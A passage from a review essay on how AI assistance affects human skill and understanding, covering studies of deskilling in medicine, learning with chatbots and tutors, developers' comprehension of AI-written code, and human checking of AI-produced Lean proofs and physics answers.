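There is little direct evidence outside these two fields. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched four medical databases in July and August 2026 and found only one study, the Polish one, that measured doctors' unassisted performance after a period with AI. He missed the Norwegian and Japanese studies, which had already been published, but they are also about colonoscopy. In radiology, *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance* covers 980 chest scans but only three radiologists, too few to distinguish an effect of AI from individual habits. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, reports no direct evidence of deskilling among them. In pathology, Duford (2026) argues in a thesis that relying on AI creates a risk of deskilling,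 but the argument is ethical and not based on measurement. Outside medicine, an older study found that accountants had forgotten how to do routine tasks when they lost their software, which was automated but did not use AI.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses in a US survey feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI. They would probably have much the same fears whether or not anyone had lost any skill, especially after wide press coverage of the Polish study.

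### Skills that people can afford to lose

Even a proven loss of skill might not be a harm. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and turn their attention to something else. They call this skill reallocation and compare it to the effects of calculators and autopilots. An endoscopist who puts less effort into scanning each frame for growths might put more into getting the whole bowel wall into view. They think this becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the automation is "absent, degraded, or misleading".

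Losing a skill is harmless only if the tool is almost always available and people can notice its mistakes without having the skill themselves. Most adults can safely forget long division because calculators are everywhere and hardly ever wrong. A commuter can safely lose the ability to navigate without satellites, since a dead phone means a delay of ten minutes, but an ambulance driver perhaps cannot. The 747 pilots' loss of navigation skills does not meet the second condition, because a pilot who cannot work out the plane's position cannot tell when the computer has it wrong.

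Colonoscopy is a harder case because the Polish doctors found no more on AI days than they had before the AI arrived. If their loss of skill was real, the software did not compensate for it. Had they found more with the AI, and had it always been on, a decline on AI-free days would hardly have mattered to patients. The software also analyses only what the camera shows. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov (2025) warn that current systems do not alert doctors who have left part of the bowel wall unexamined. A doctor who waits for the software to mark growths could miss one that never came into view.

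The argument also assumes that people use the freed attention well, which researchers rarely measure. Casner and colleagues noted that cockpit automation was supposed to give pilots more time to follow the flight's progress. When the navigation computer was on, the pilots reported thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, compared with 5% when they had to navigate themselves.

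### No study has varied the quality of the AI

We can't tell from these studies whether a better system causes a greater loss of skill. The Polish and Norwegian teams each compared using one AI product with using none. The products came from different makers, but the two studies differed in so many other ways that we couldn't attribute a difference in their results to the software. Casner and colleagues varied how much automation the pilots used during the test, but not the capability of the automation they had flown with for years.

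Whether experienced professionals lose skill may well depend on how good the tool is. In Norway, the experienced doctors found no more with the AI than without it, so they had little reason to rely on it and little chance to lose skill. A system that clearly outperformed them might have changed their habits more. Testing this would require the kind of trial described earlier, which compares weak and strong systems, with a final test in which the doctors use neither.

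## Testing whether learners still acquire skill

To detect never-skilling, researchers have to compare people who practised with AI to people who practised without it, and then test both groups without AI. They can't compare beginners with their own earlier performance, the way the colonoscopy studies did with doctors, because beginners have no earlier skill to lose.

The marks people get with the AI are a poor measure of learning, because a pupil who copies a correct answer scores as well as one who worked it out. The drop in marks when they lose the AI, which Trattner calls the tool-removal cost, is also a poor measure, because it only reflects how much the AI was helping.

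### Better practice, worse exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. In the autumn term of 2023, the pupils had four 90-minute maths sessions. In each, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised, and they then took a closed-book exam with problems very similar to the practice ones.

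Each class was randomly assigned to practise with only its textbook and notes, with an open chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a guided tutor based on the same model. Teachers had supplied the tutor with correct solutions and common mistakes, and it was instructed to give hints but never the full solution.

Pupils without AI scored 28% on the practice problems. The open chatbot raised practice scores by 14 percentage points and the guided tutor by 36, which are relative gains of 48% and 127%. In the exam, pupils who had practised without AI scored 32%, while those who had used the open chatbot scored about 27%, a relative loss of 17%. Pupils who had used the guided tutor scored within half a point of those who had practised without AI. The standard errors suggest that the open chatbot lowered exam scores by between 1 and 10 points, and that the guided tutor changed them by no more than about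 3 points either way.

The open chatbot more likely harmed pupils because most of them copied its answers, and so missed the practice, than because it taught them wrong methods. When Bastani and colleagues asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. But pupils did not fall significantly further behind on exam problems whose practice versions the chatbot often got wrong through faulty reasoning. Its arithmetic slips also lowered their practice scores about as much as its faulty reasoning did, which suggests copying, since pupils should have found the slips easier to catch.

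The pupils did not notice the effect on their learning. Those with the open chatbot did not think they had learned less than others, and those with the guided tutor wrongly believed they had done better in the exam.

### Giving up sooner

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with US adults recruited online. Participants worked through a series of problems and were randomly assigned to do so with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model already had the solutions, so participants could get a correct answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the model without warning and set three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and because there was no penalty for wrong answers, the researchers treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

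In the first experiment, on fractions, people who had used the AI solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for the comparison group. Part of this gap probably came from how the researchers excluded participants. They removed people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants with the AI could pass that test by copying its answers. This removed 26% of the comparison group and only 3% of the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people before giving them the AI, and the gap was smaller, at 71% against 77%. The AI group also skipped slightly more problems, but that difference could be due to chance.

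The third experiment used practice reading questions for the SAT, a US college admissions test. People who had used the AI answered 76% of the final questions correctly, compared with 89% for the others, and skipped 8%, compared with 1%.

These adults had learned fractions and reading long before, so the experiments do not show anyone failing to acquire a skill. The comparison group had just practiced on similar problems, while many in the AI group had not. Participants also received the same payment however well they did, so they had little reason to persist once they lost access to the AI. Still, learners who give up sooner get less practice, which could matter if they did so every day.

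How people used the AI seems to matter too. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had mainly asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the comparison group's 77%. But people chose how to use the AI, and the 12% who said they had not used it solved 89%. They had worked under nearly the same conditions as the comparison group, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. Such differences may also explain part of the gap between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers.

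### Programmers learning a new tool

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 mostly junior software engineers a task that was new to all of them. The engineers had 35 minutes to write two features with Trio, a Python library that helps a program handle several tasks at once. Some worked with an AI assistant and some without, and all knew that a quiz would follow.

Anthropic, which ran the study, reports in a summary that the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%. It also describes the AI group's score as 17% lower, but a drop from 67% to 50% is 17 percentage points, or about 25%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The groups' scores differed most on debugging questions. Engineers without AI ran into more errors while coding and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin suspect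 that this taught them to debug.

Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to identify six ways that engineers worked with the assistant. The twelve engineers who relied on it to write or repair their code averaged about 33% on the quiz. Another twelve asked it to explain things, either alongside the code it wrote or while they wrote their own. They averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the engineers without AI. Two of those twelve had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result, and they averaged 86%. Only two to seven people followed each pattern, and the groups may also have differed in curiosity or ability.

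*Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) describes similar experiences at work. Most of the junior developers interviewed said they learned less deeply with AI. In 12 of 13 accounts, they had stopped asking senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to choose, and asked them only about matters such as the project's conventions and architecture. The Turkish pupils misjudged their own learning, which is a reason not to rely too much on these developers' impressions.

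### When help is cheap

People may learn less because help is so easy to get. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* by varying how many points people lost when they asked for help. In the study, 124 adults solved puzzles by putting six objects in order according to a set of rules. Everyone first worked alone. During the next 20 minutes, two of the three groups could ask a simulated AI for help, and it showed them the correct position of one object each time. Participants earned one point for each solved puzzle and lost 0.1 points per request in one group and 0.18 in the other. Finally, everyone worked alone again.

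People asked for help about twice as often when it was cheap (6.7 requests on average) as when it was expensive (3.3). All three groups got faster, but the group with cheap help improved least, by 1.3 correctly placed objects per minute, compared with 1.7 for the group with expensive help and 2.0 for the group with none. In the last round the groups were equally accurate, but people given cheap help earlier took 112 seconds per puzzle, about 20 seconds longer than those given none.

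The evidence that cheap help slowed learning is weak. The differences in requests and in improvement met only a lenient statistical threshold, under which chance alone would produce a positive result up to one time in ten. The difference in final speed is more convincing. Wu and colleagues also found that people who spent more time thinking before they asked for help improved more, while the number of requests made no difference. People chose how long to think, so this result may partly reflect existing differences between them.

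The experiment also shows that assisted work is a poor guide to skill. When Wu and colleagues used people's performance in the middle round to predict how they would do in the last round, the predictions were too high for people who had used help and too low for everyone else.

### People who learned more with AI

Some studies, however, suggest that people can learn from AI assistance. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied customer-support agents whose employer gave them an assistant that suggested replies. Inexperienced agents gained the most. During outages, agents who had used the assistant for some time still dealt with customers faster than they had before they got it. They appear to have learned from reading good replies, although speed is only part of the job and the outages were not randomly assigned.

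*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared a custom AI tutor with Harvard physics classes in which students solved problems together and got feedback from the lecturer. Each student had one lesson of each kind, in random order. Students learned significantly more in less time with the tutor. Oreopoulos and Low note in *One Click Away* (2026) that their gains were roughly twice as large as in the classes.

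Unlike an ordinary chatbot, the tutor was told to have students think about a problem and try it before it revealed the answer, according to the US broadcaster KQED, and was given the feedback notes that Kestin planned to use in class. Students took the test immediately after each lesson, so we don't know how much they remembered later. The tutor also let them work at their own pace, which might account for some of the gain.

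In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) gave 274 people maths problems with hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no help. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group with no help, but its gains did not differ significantly from those of the group with human-written hints.

Oreopoulos and Low ran the longest trial, in 18 middle schools in Tennessee over two school years. They randomly assigned some year groups to use the practice website Khan Academy in their daily remedial maths sessions, along with its AI tutor Khanmigo, which coaches pupils without giving them answers. The other year groups continued with their usual mix of teaching and practice software. The researchers measured progress with the district's regular maths tests rather than a quiz given minutes after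 practice.

Year groups with Khanmigo gained an extra 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, or about 1.3 national percentile ranks per term. This gain is small, and earlier research suggests that pupils get about as much from the same website without an AI tutor. Nearly all pupils tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of pupils' messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The gain may therefore have come entirely from extra practice. The trial found no harm from offering Khanmigo for two years, but it cannot show how heavy use affects pupils.

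### Tools designed to protect learning

Giving hints instead of answers prevented the loss in Turkey, but *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that withholding answers can discourage weaker learners, and that people get around the restriction when they can use an unrestricted chatbot. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer learning modes that ask guiding questions, but a pupil who wants to finish quickly has little reason to use one.

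Maier and colleagues therefore tested designs that leave the answers available. In their experiment, 704 UK adults practised fractions and then took a test without AI, which they knew was coming. Some practised with an assistant that gave general guidance unless they explicitly asked for the full answer. They scored 62% on the test, and people who practised without AI scored 65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of the people with this assistant asked for a full answer, which may explain why the loss was smaller than in other experiments. However, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a 6-point loss like the one in Liu's second experiment.

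Some participants also got a short message after each problem describing how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and something to notice about their own understanding. These messages roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a full answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of a correct answer on the later test by about half (odds ratio 1.51). Both results only just passed the planned statistical tests. Other participants earned fewer points when they asked for more help. They used the assistant less, but did not score higher on the test.

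The table shows average scores on the final test, which everyone took without AI.

| Study | Help during practice | Practised with AI | Practised without AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bastani and colleagues | Open chatbot | 27% | 32% |
| Bastani and colleagues | Guided tutor, hints only | 32% | 32% |
| Liu and colleagues, second fractions experiment | Full answers on request | 71% | 77% |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | Full answers on request | 76% | 89% |
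| Shen and Tamkin | Coding assistant | 50% | 67% |
| Maier and colleagues | Guidance, full answers on request | 62% | 65% |
| Maier and colleagues | The same, with prompts to reflect | 67% | 65% |

In these experiments, the protective designs bring learners back to about the level of people who practised without AI, but neither clearly raises them above it. AI can improve learning, since learners did better with the Harvard tutor than in a well-taught class, and better with ChatGPT's hints than with no help. But the Harvard result comes from two lessons at one selective university, and "no help" is a low standard for a pupil who has a teacher.

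### Short studies, small samples and skills people may not need

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less. The Turkish one covered about 15% of a term's maths, but each exam came directly after practice. Learners might catch up later, or they might fall further behind as each topic builds on the last. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates showed lasting losses after coursework with AI. But *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Versus Traditional Learning and Long-Term Knowledge Retention* reports that medical students scored higher after studying with AI than after traditional study, both a week and a month later. That study is weaker evidence because every student used the two methods in the same order and on different topics.

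Small sample size is a problem mainly for the programming study, which had 52 people. Its result is unlikely to be due to chance, but by a rough calculation the true gap could be anywhere from about 4 to 30 points. Maier and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of coding studies in which generative AI had no significant effect on learning. The Turkish experiment and Liu's second experiment were much larger and found smaller losses, of 5 or 6 points.

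A more fundamental objection is that people may never again have to do these tasks alone. Few adults need to add fractions by hand, and an engineer who always has an assistant may not need to remember how Trio works. If so, a lower score on an unassisted test may not matter much.

This objection is stronger for Trio than for school mathematics. Liu and colleagues argue that pupils need fractions to learn algebra, so a skill can matter even if adults never use it directly. Beginners also cannot easily tell which skills are safe to skip. People can do without a skill if they can still notice the tool's mistakes, but the Turkish pupils often failed to correct the chatbot's errors. Shen and Tamkin tested debugging for a similar reason, because engineers who let AI write their code still need to find out why it fails. A fairer test for such engineers might let them keep the AI and measure whether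 they catch its mistakes.

### Whether stronger models make the effect larger

None of these experiments randomly assigned learners to weaker and stronger models, so we do not know how a model's strength affects learning. The Turkish data allow a rough check, because GPT-4 was much more reliable on some problems than on others. Bastani and colleagues' estimates imply that on practice problems GPT-4 always got right, the open chatbot raised scores by 36 points, compared with 14 on average. But the loss on the matching exam problems was about 3.5 points, which was no larger than the average loss and not clearly different from zero. The problems GPT-4 got right may also have been easier, so this is only weak evidence that a more accurate model does no extra harm.

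The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant difference in learning between studies that used ChatGPT-4 and those that used the weaker ChatGPT-3.5. It suggests that the students' tasks rarely required more than the older model could do. The studies differed in many other ways, though, and both models are now old.

If that explanation is right, a better model may do little more harm on exercises that existing models can already solve, because a pupil who copies the answer misses the practice either way. But a better model can also solve exercises that earlier models could not, so pupils can skip practice in more skills. GPT-4 correctly answered only about half of the Turkish pupils' practice problems, and a stronger model might have answered nearly all of them.

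A stronger model could also be a better tutor. The guided tutor in Turkey had the correct solutions, as a more accurate model might, and pupils who used it did no worse in the exam than those without AI. The effect of greater capability may therefore depend on whether learners use the model to get explanations or finished answers. A trial could test this by giving some learners hints and others answers at each level of model quality.

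## Judging whether people understand the code and proofs that AI produces

Suppose a model writes a payroll program that pays every employee the right amount. The accounts department can confirm this by checking a month of payslips by hand, without learning why the program subtracts pension contributions before it calculates tax. When the tax rules change, someone has to alter the program without breaking the parts that work, and a department that knows only that the payslips were right may be unable to do that.

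A person can know that a result is correct without knowing why, or know why without being able to change or extend it. Someone who writes a program or proof unaided usually gains all three kinds of understanding. AI can give people a correct result without an understanding of why it works, because tests or a proof checker can confirm code or a proof that nobody has read. An assessor who looks only at the quality of the output will therefore miss a loss of understanding.

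### Code that people approve without comment

Claude wrote more than 90% of the code contributed at Anthropic in September 2026, according to a securities filing reported by the news site Infobae. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their code. These figures don't measure how well people understand the code. For evidence of that, Bodkin and colleagues could quote only remarks by staff. One OpenAI researcher barely looks at raw code any more, and an Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

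Better records come from a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed the company's 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The study counted pull requests, proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. The average active developer opened 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The paper attributes roughly a 1.5-fold increase to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, so the study could not determine how much of it was due to AI.

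The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from 19% to 84%. By a rough calculation, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew ninefold.

Even so, the share of changes that developers later reverted (undid) did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is reasonable, because a large increase in broken code would have forced developers to undo a lot of it. But a developer reverts a change only after noticing a fault, tracing it to that change and deciding that undoing it is easier than repairing it. The rate therefore misses faults nobody has found yet and faults somebody fixed with a further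 change. It also falls when pull requests grow faster than reversions. By He and colleagues' estimates, developers made about 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reversions, so the share fell even though the number of reversions rose.

Reversion rates are an even weaker measure of understanding. As long as the model's code works, a team may have the same rate whether it can explain every line or none. Poor understanding could raise the rate, because people who can't repair a fault may undo the whole change, or lower it, because they may overlook faults that a better-informed team would have caught.

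In open-source projects, 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else, according to *On Autopilot?* (2026). Automated reviewers don't necessarily reduce the workload of the experienced developers who maintain a project. After projects adopted GitHub's AI reviewer, maintainers dealt with about 14% more comments per pull request and reviewed 10% more pull requests, according to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026). *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) reports that core developers reviewed 6.5% more code after GitHub introduced Copilot, while their own coding output dropped by 19%.

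### More code, but not many more releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compares three generations of AI coding tools, using data on more than 100,000 developers. Autocomplete raised coding activity by 40%. The cumulative increase reached 140% with agents that people direct step by step, and 180% with agents that work autonomously. But according to a summary by MIT Sloan, the developers started only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases. App downloads did not rise to match.

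Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks, the steps between writing and shipping code that still need people. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, so extra AI output does little to make up for a shortage of human work. Understanding the code well enough to release it may be one of these bottlenecks. But developers also have to decide what is worth building, and many may never have meant to release what they made with an agent.

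If a lack of understanding holds releases back, the delay protects users, because code isn't released until somebody has had time to read it. But towards the end of the period, the company that He and colleagues studied began to avoid this delay by letting AI review and approve some pull requests automatically.

### Testing developers on code they have just produced

Some developers interviewed for *Beyond the Commit* (2026) felt that knowing their code deeply helped them fix faults in live systems faster, although one said that if the code just works, you accept it. Two experiments from 2026 tested what people knew about their own programs, whereas Shen and Tamkin's quiz had tested what engineers learned about a programming library.

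In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short piece of Java code by hand, produced another with a chatbot and, for a third task, read only the description. The researchers checked that the code worked, then planted four or five errors in each program and asked participants to find them. Participants did not know beforehand that they would have to do this.

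| | Code written by hand | Code produced with the chatbot | Code never seen before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Time per error found, adjusted | 32.5 seconds | 41.6 seconds | 87.2 seconds |

Participants knew the chatbot's code far better than a stranger's and slightly less well than their own, though the gap between the chatbot's code and their own was only just statistically significant. Part of that gap came from memory. Participants said they recognised 59% of the errors they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the chatbot's code.

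For such small tasks the chatbot seems worth using. It saved about ten minutes of programming and added about 30 seconds to the search for errors, though people also missed more of them. Several participants expected the gap to widen with larger programs. The model was also weak by current standards. When the researchers tried it ten times on one of the three tasks, its first attempt failed every time. Anyone who used it for that task therefore had to examine and correct the code, which people have less reason to do when a model gets everything right at the first attempt.

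Self-assessment would have missed much of the difference in understanding. 18 of the 33 participants who rated their understanding gave the same rating to the code they had written and the code they had generated with AI.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, found a larger gap with a tool that does more of the work. They gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a browser game similar to noughts and crosses. Half had an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write the program themselves. Students with the agent met more of the requirements and finished sooner, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code.

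All the students then had to add new features without the agent. Those who had used it did only slightly better than the others, even though they were building on better first versions. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. This comparison is less convincing than it seems, because it matches weaker programmers who had the agent's help with stronger programmers who wrote an equally good first version alone.

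The agent group did about as well as the other group when the researchers showed students a piece of their own code and asked how a given change would affect the game. Students in the agent group could probably work out the answer by reading the code in front of them, but they struggled more to recall what their program contained and what its parts were for.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematics is a cleaner example because a computer can settle whether a proof is correct. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular software for this among mathematicians. Someone writes a theorem's statement and proof as computer code, and Lean rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. A reader can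 therefore accept the proof as correct without trusting whoever wrote it or understanding the argument.

A reader needs to check that the statement in the code is the theorem they care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. A careless programmer may write "natural numbers" instead, which include zero in Lean. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, although the checker would reject any attempted proof.

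The danger is greater when a wrong statement happens to be provable, or when code proves less than the paper does. In October 2026 OpenAI released proofs of hundreds of mathematical results. Of the 290 that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena. OpenAI had not said that it did. For example, the code for a paper on a problem open since 1960 proves one of the paper's corollaries instead of its main theorem.

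Checking a statement can itself take a lot of work. The AI company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Lean could also contain a bug that lets a false proof through, as has happened before, though the Xena post still considers a successful check an important signal.

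Checking a formal proof doesn't require a person to know why the theorem is true. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. They could hardly have finished it without learning the argument in detail. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days. It has 13 million lines, about five times as many as Lean's shared library of mathematics. According to the Xena post, its author could not run the check until Anthropic lent him a much larger computer.

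### Proofs that arrive before anyone understands them

One of the October proofs settled the Unique Games Conjecture. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximation method is NP-hard, which almost certainly means that no fast algorithm can do it. The proof came with a Lean certificate. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost none of the new proofs had yet been understood by any human.

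He quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She found the paper's central construction bizarre, and the paper so badly written that "it's impossible to read it without AI help". When she asked OpenAI's model Astra what one part of the construction achieved, it pieced together an answer from claims scattered throughout the paper. She also thought there was a lot to learn from the proof, and that mathematics could become "heavenly" for people who have creative ideas and could use AI to help check them.

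OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, about how sharply waves can focus, on 18 October. A Lean version was ready the next day, and OpenAI published both a week later, as it explained in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The whole proof had therefore been checked in Lean before outside mathematicians could read it.

However, a proof by AI can be short and clear. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of that space into itself, leaving aside trivial cases. The paper constructs an operator that does not. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and proof checkers accepted a formal version, according to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras. Specialists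 can read the whole construction, though they may still want to know which other operators behave this way and why.

Mathematicians disagree about how much they could lose. Akshay Venkatesh, a winner of the Fields Medal, warned in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that his colleagues risk losing direct experience of mathematical understanding. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with a remark by the mathematician Bill Thurston that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." On that view, a proof that nobody can follow lacks most of what mathematics is meant to produce.

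Bessis also gives a reason to fear that nobody will do the job. He once announced his best theorem on a conference slide and never wrote up the proof, hoping that a younger mathematician would. He now thinks that claiming the result destroyed anyone else's incentive to write it up. AI could remove that incentive for hundreds of theorems at once.

So far, mathematicians have found a new incentive, at least for famous problems. In October, as rumours of an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture spread, three computer scientists were still racing to publish their own milestone, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). A month later, the magazine's *Transformation* described a competition to find the shortest and simplest version of a proof that AI had already found. The theorem rules out Landau-Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions to the expected behaviour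 of prime numbers. Within weeks, mathematicians had posted a series of simpler proofs, one only three pages long.

They relied on AI for this too. Ben Green of the University of Oxford obtained an elegant version through conversations with Astra and wrote that "no human originality is claimed". Bryce Kerr, who assembled another, generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks a model to explain the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself and goes back with questions when he gets stuck. Filling in the details is real work, and he points out that the process resembles asking a human author about a paper.

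People have also extended what AI found. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. Human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine.

These successes concern problems that many experts cared about, including Landau-Siegel zeros, which some had studied for decades. The proof of a minor theorem may go unread for much longer. Clearer writing would help in both cases. On a social network for mathematicians, theHigherGeometer (2026) relayed a colleague's view that readable explanations will come but will take time. The colleague also asked why OpenAI had not used AI to produce better write-ups, since someone had got a clearer version of the Unique Games proof just by asking Claude for one.

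### When the answer key is wrong

In physics, a person usually has to check the answer, and that person may be less reliable than the model. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day, and GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right.

At first Astra appeared to have made several more mistakes. When the researchers went back to the physicists who had set those problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the physicists corrected them, Astra's answers turned out to be right. The researchers found these errors because Astra's answers differed from the physicists' solutions, so they could have missed a mistake that Astra and a physicist had both made.

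Chandra and colleagues graded only final answers, which were numbers that are hard to guess. A correct number doesn't show that the physicist who receives it knows how it was derived or could adapt the calculation to a new case. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46 problems right and its errors were subtle, while weaker models made some errors that an expert would have spotted. For instance, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 applied formulas for five-dimensional spacetime to a four-dimensional problem. If this pattern holds generally, people will need more understanding to catch the errors of better systems, even though those systems make fewer.

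Physicists may also get less practice. Supervisors used to assign calculations like these as first research projects, which taught students the techniques and gave them an original result. Chandra and colleagues think this is no longer appropriate unless everyone understands that the student is doing it purely as an exercise.

### More papers than people can screen

On 1 October 2026 arXiv, a server where physicists and mathematicians post papers before journals publish them, limited each submitter to two papers a month. It explained in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363, and that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". It called the limit a stopgap in response to AI. Submissions still rose in October, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education.

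Moderators have found it hard to keep up even this light review, which screens papers for suitability but doesn't verify the results. Bodkin and colleagues similarly expect the volume of AI output in software to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces anything that experts couldn't understand if they had time. Where that is true, the loss of understanding depends mainly on how much people delegate, and an organisation could limit it by accepting less output.

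### Tests an assessor could run

Bodkin and colleagues propose what they call comprehension audits for AI companies. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, and the people responsible for it explain it without using AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. They must know the design and behaviour of the code thoroughly, but they don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because the industry as a whole can't. No single person needs to know everything, as long as somebody on the team understands each key part. If the team fails, work that depends on that piece stops until they have caught up.

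An interview like this could work in any organisation, but articulate people may pass it without understanding the work. An assessor can also set tasks with answers that are easy to check. In the payroll example, the assessor could ask a maintainer what would happen to part-time employees' payslips if the program calculated tax before subtracting pension contributions, then make the change in a copy of the program and compare the results with the maintainer's answer. The result with Balepur's students suggests not showing the maintainer the relevant code first. Asking which parts of the program the change would affect reveals more about what the maintainer understands.

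An assessor can test whether people can find faults by planting a few errors in a copy of the program, as Oertel and colleagues did. Asking for a small new feature tests whether they can extend the code. For a proof, the assessor could ask which step fails without a certain assumption, or whether the same argument would prove something stronger. The assessor could ask a physicist to predict how an answer changes as one quantity shrinks to zero, before anyone runs the calculation.

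Scores on such tests mean little without a comparison. A lower benchmark is the score of a competent programmer who has never seen the code, and a higher one is the team's score on code it wrote by hand. In Oertel's experiment, people found two thirds of the errors in unfamiliar code, so a maintainer who finds the same share may know no more than a stranger. The assessor should also give some tasks with AI and some without. Tasks with AI show whether people can work out an answer in the time available, as Kerr does with proofs. Tasks without it show what people already know, which matters more when a live system fails and must be fixed quickly.

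Neither Oertel nor Balepur compared weaker and stronger models. A company could do so by randomly assigning similar tasks to an older and a newer model, keeping the amount of code and the time for review the same, and testing the maintainers a month later.

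## Judging whether users can and do check the AI they rely on

A company can test a payroll program, and a mathematician can check a proof with Lean, but most of what people get from AI can't be checked this way. A doctor who receives a suggested diagnosis from an AI can look at the reasons for it if they are visible, or compare it with her own judgement of the patient if she makes the effort.

### Where the opacity comes from

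A language model computes its answers with billions of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted until the model predicts text well. The developers can look up every weight and repeat every calculation, but they learn little from this, because hardly any weight means anything by itself and each answer depends on a vast number of them. If a tenant rejected by a screening model asked the company that built it for the reason, the company could give him every calculation and still not know why he was turned down.

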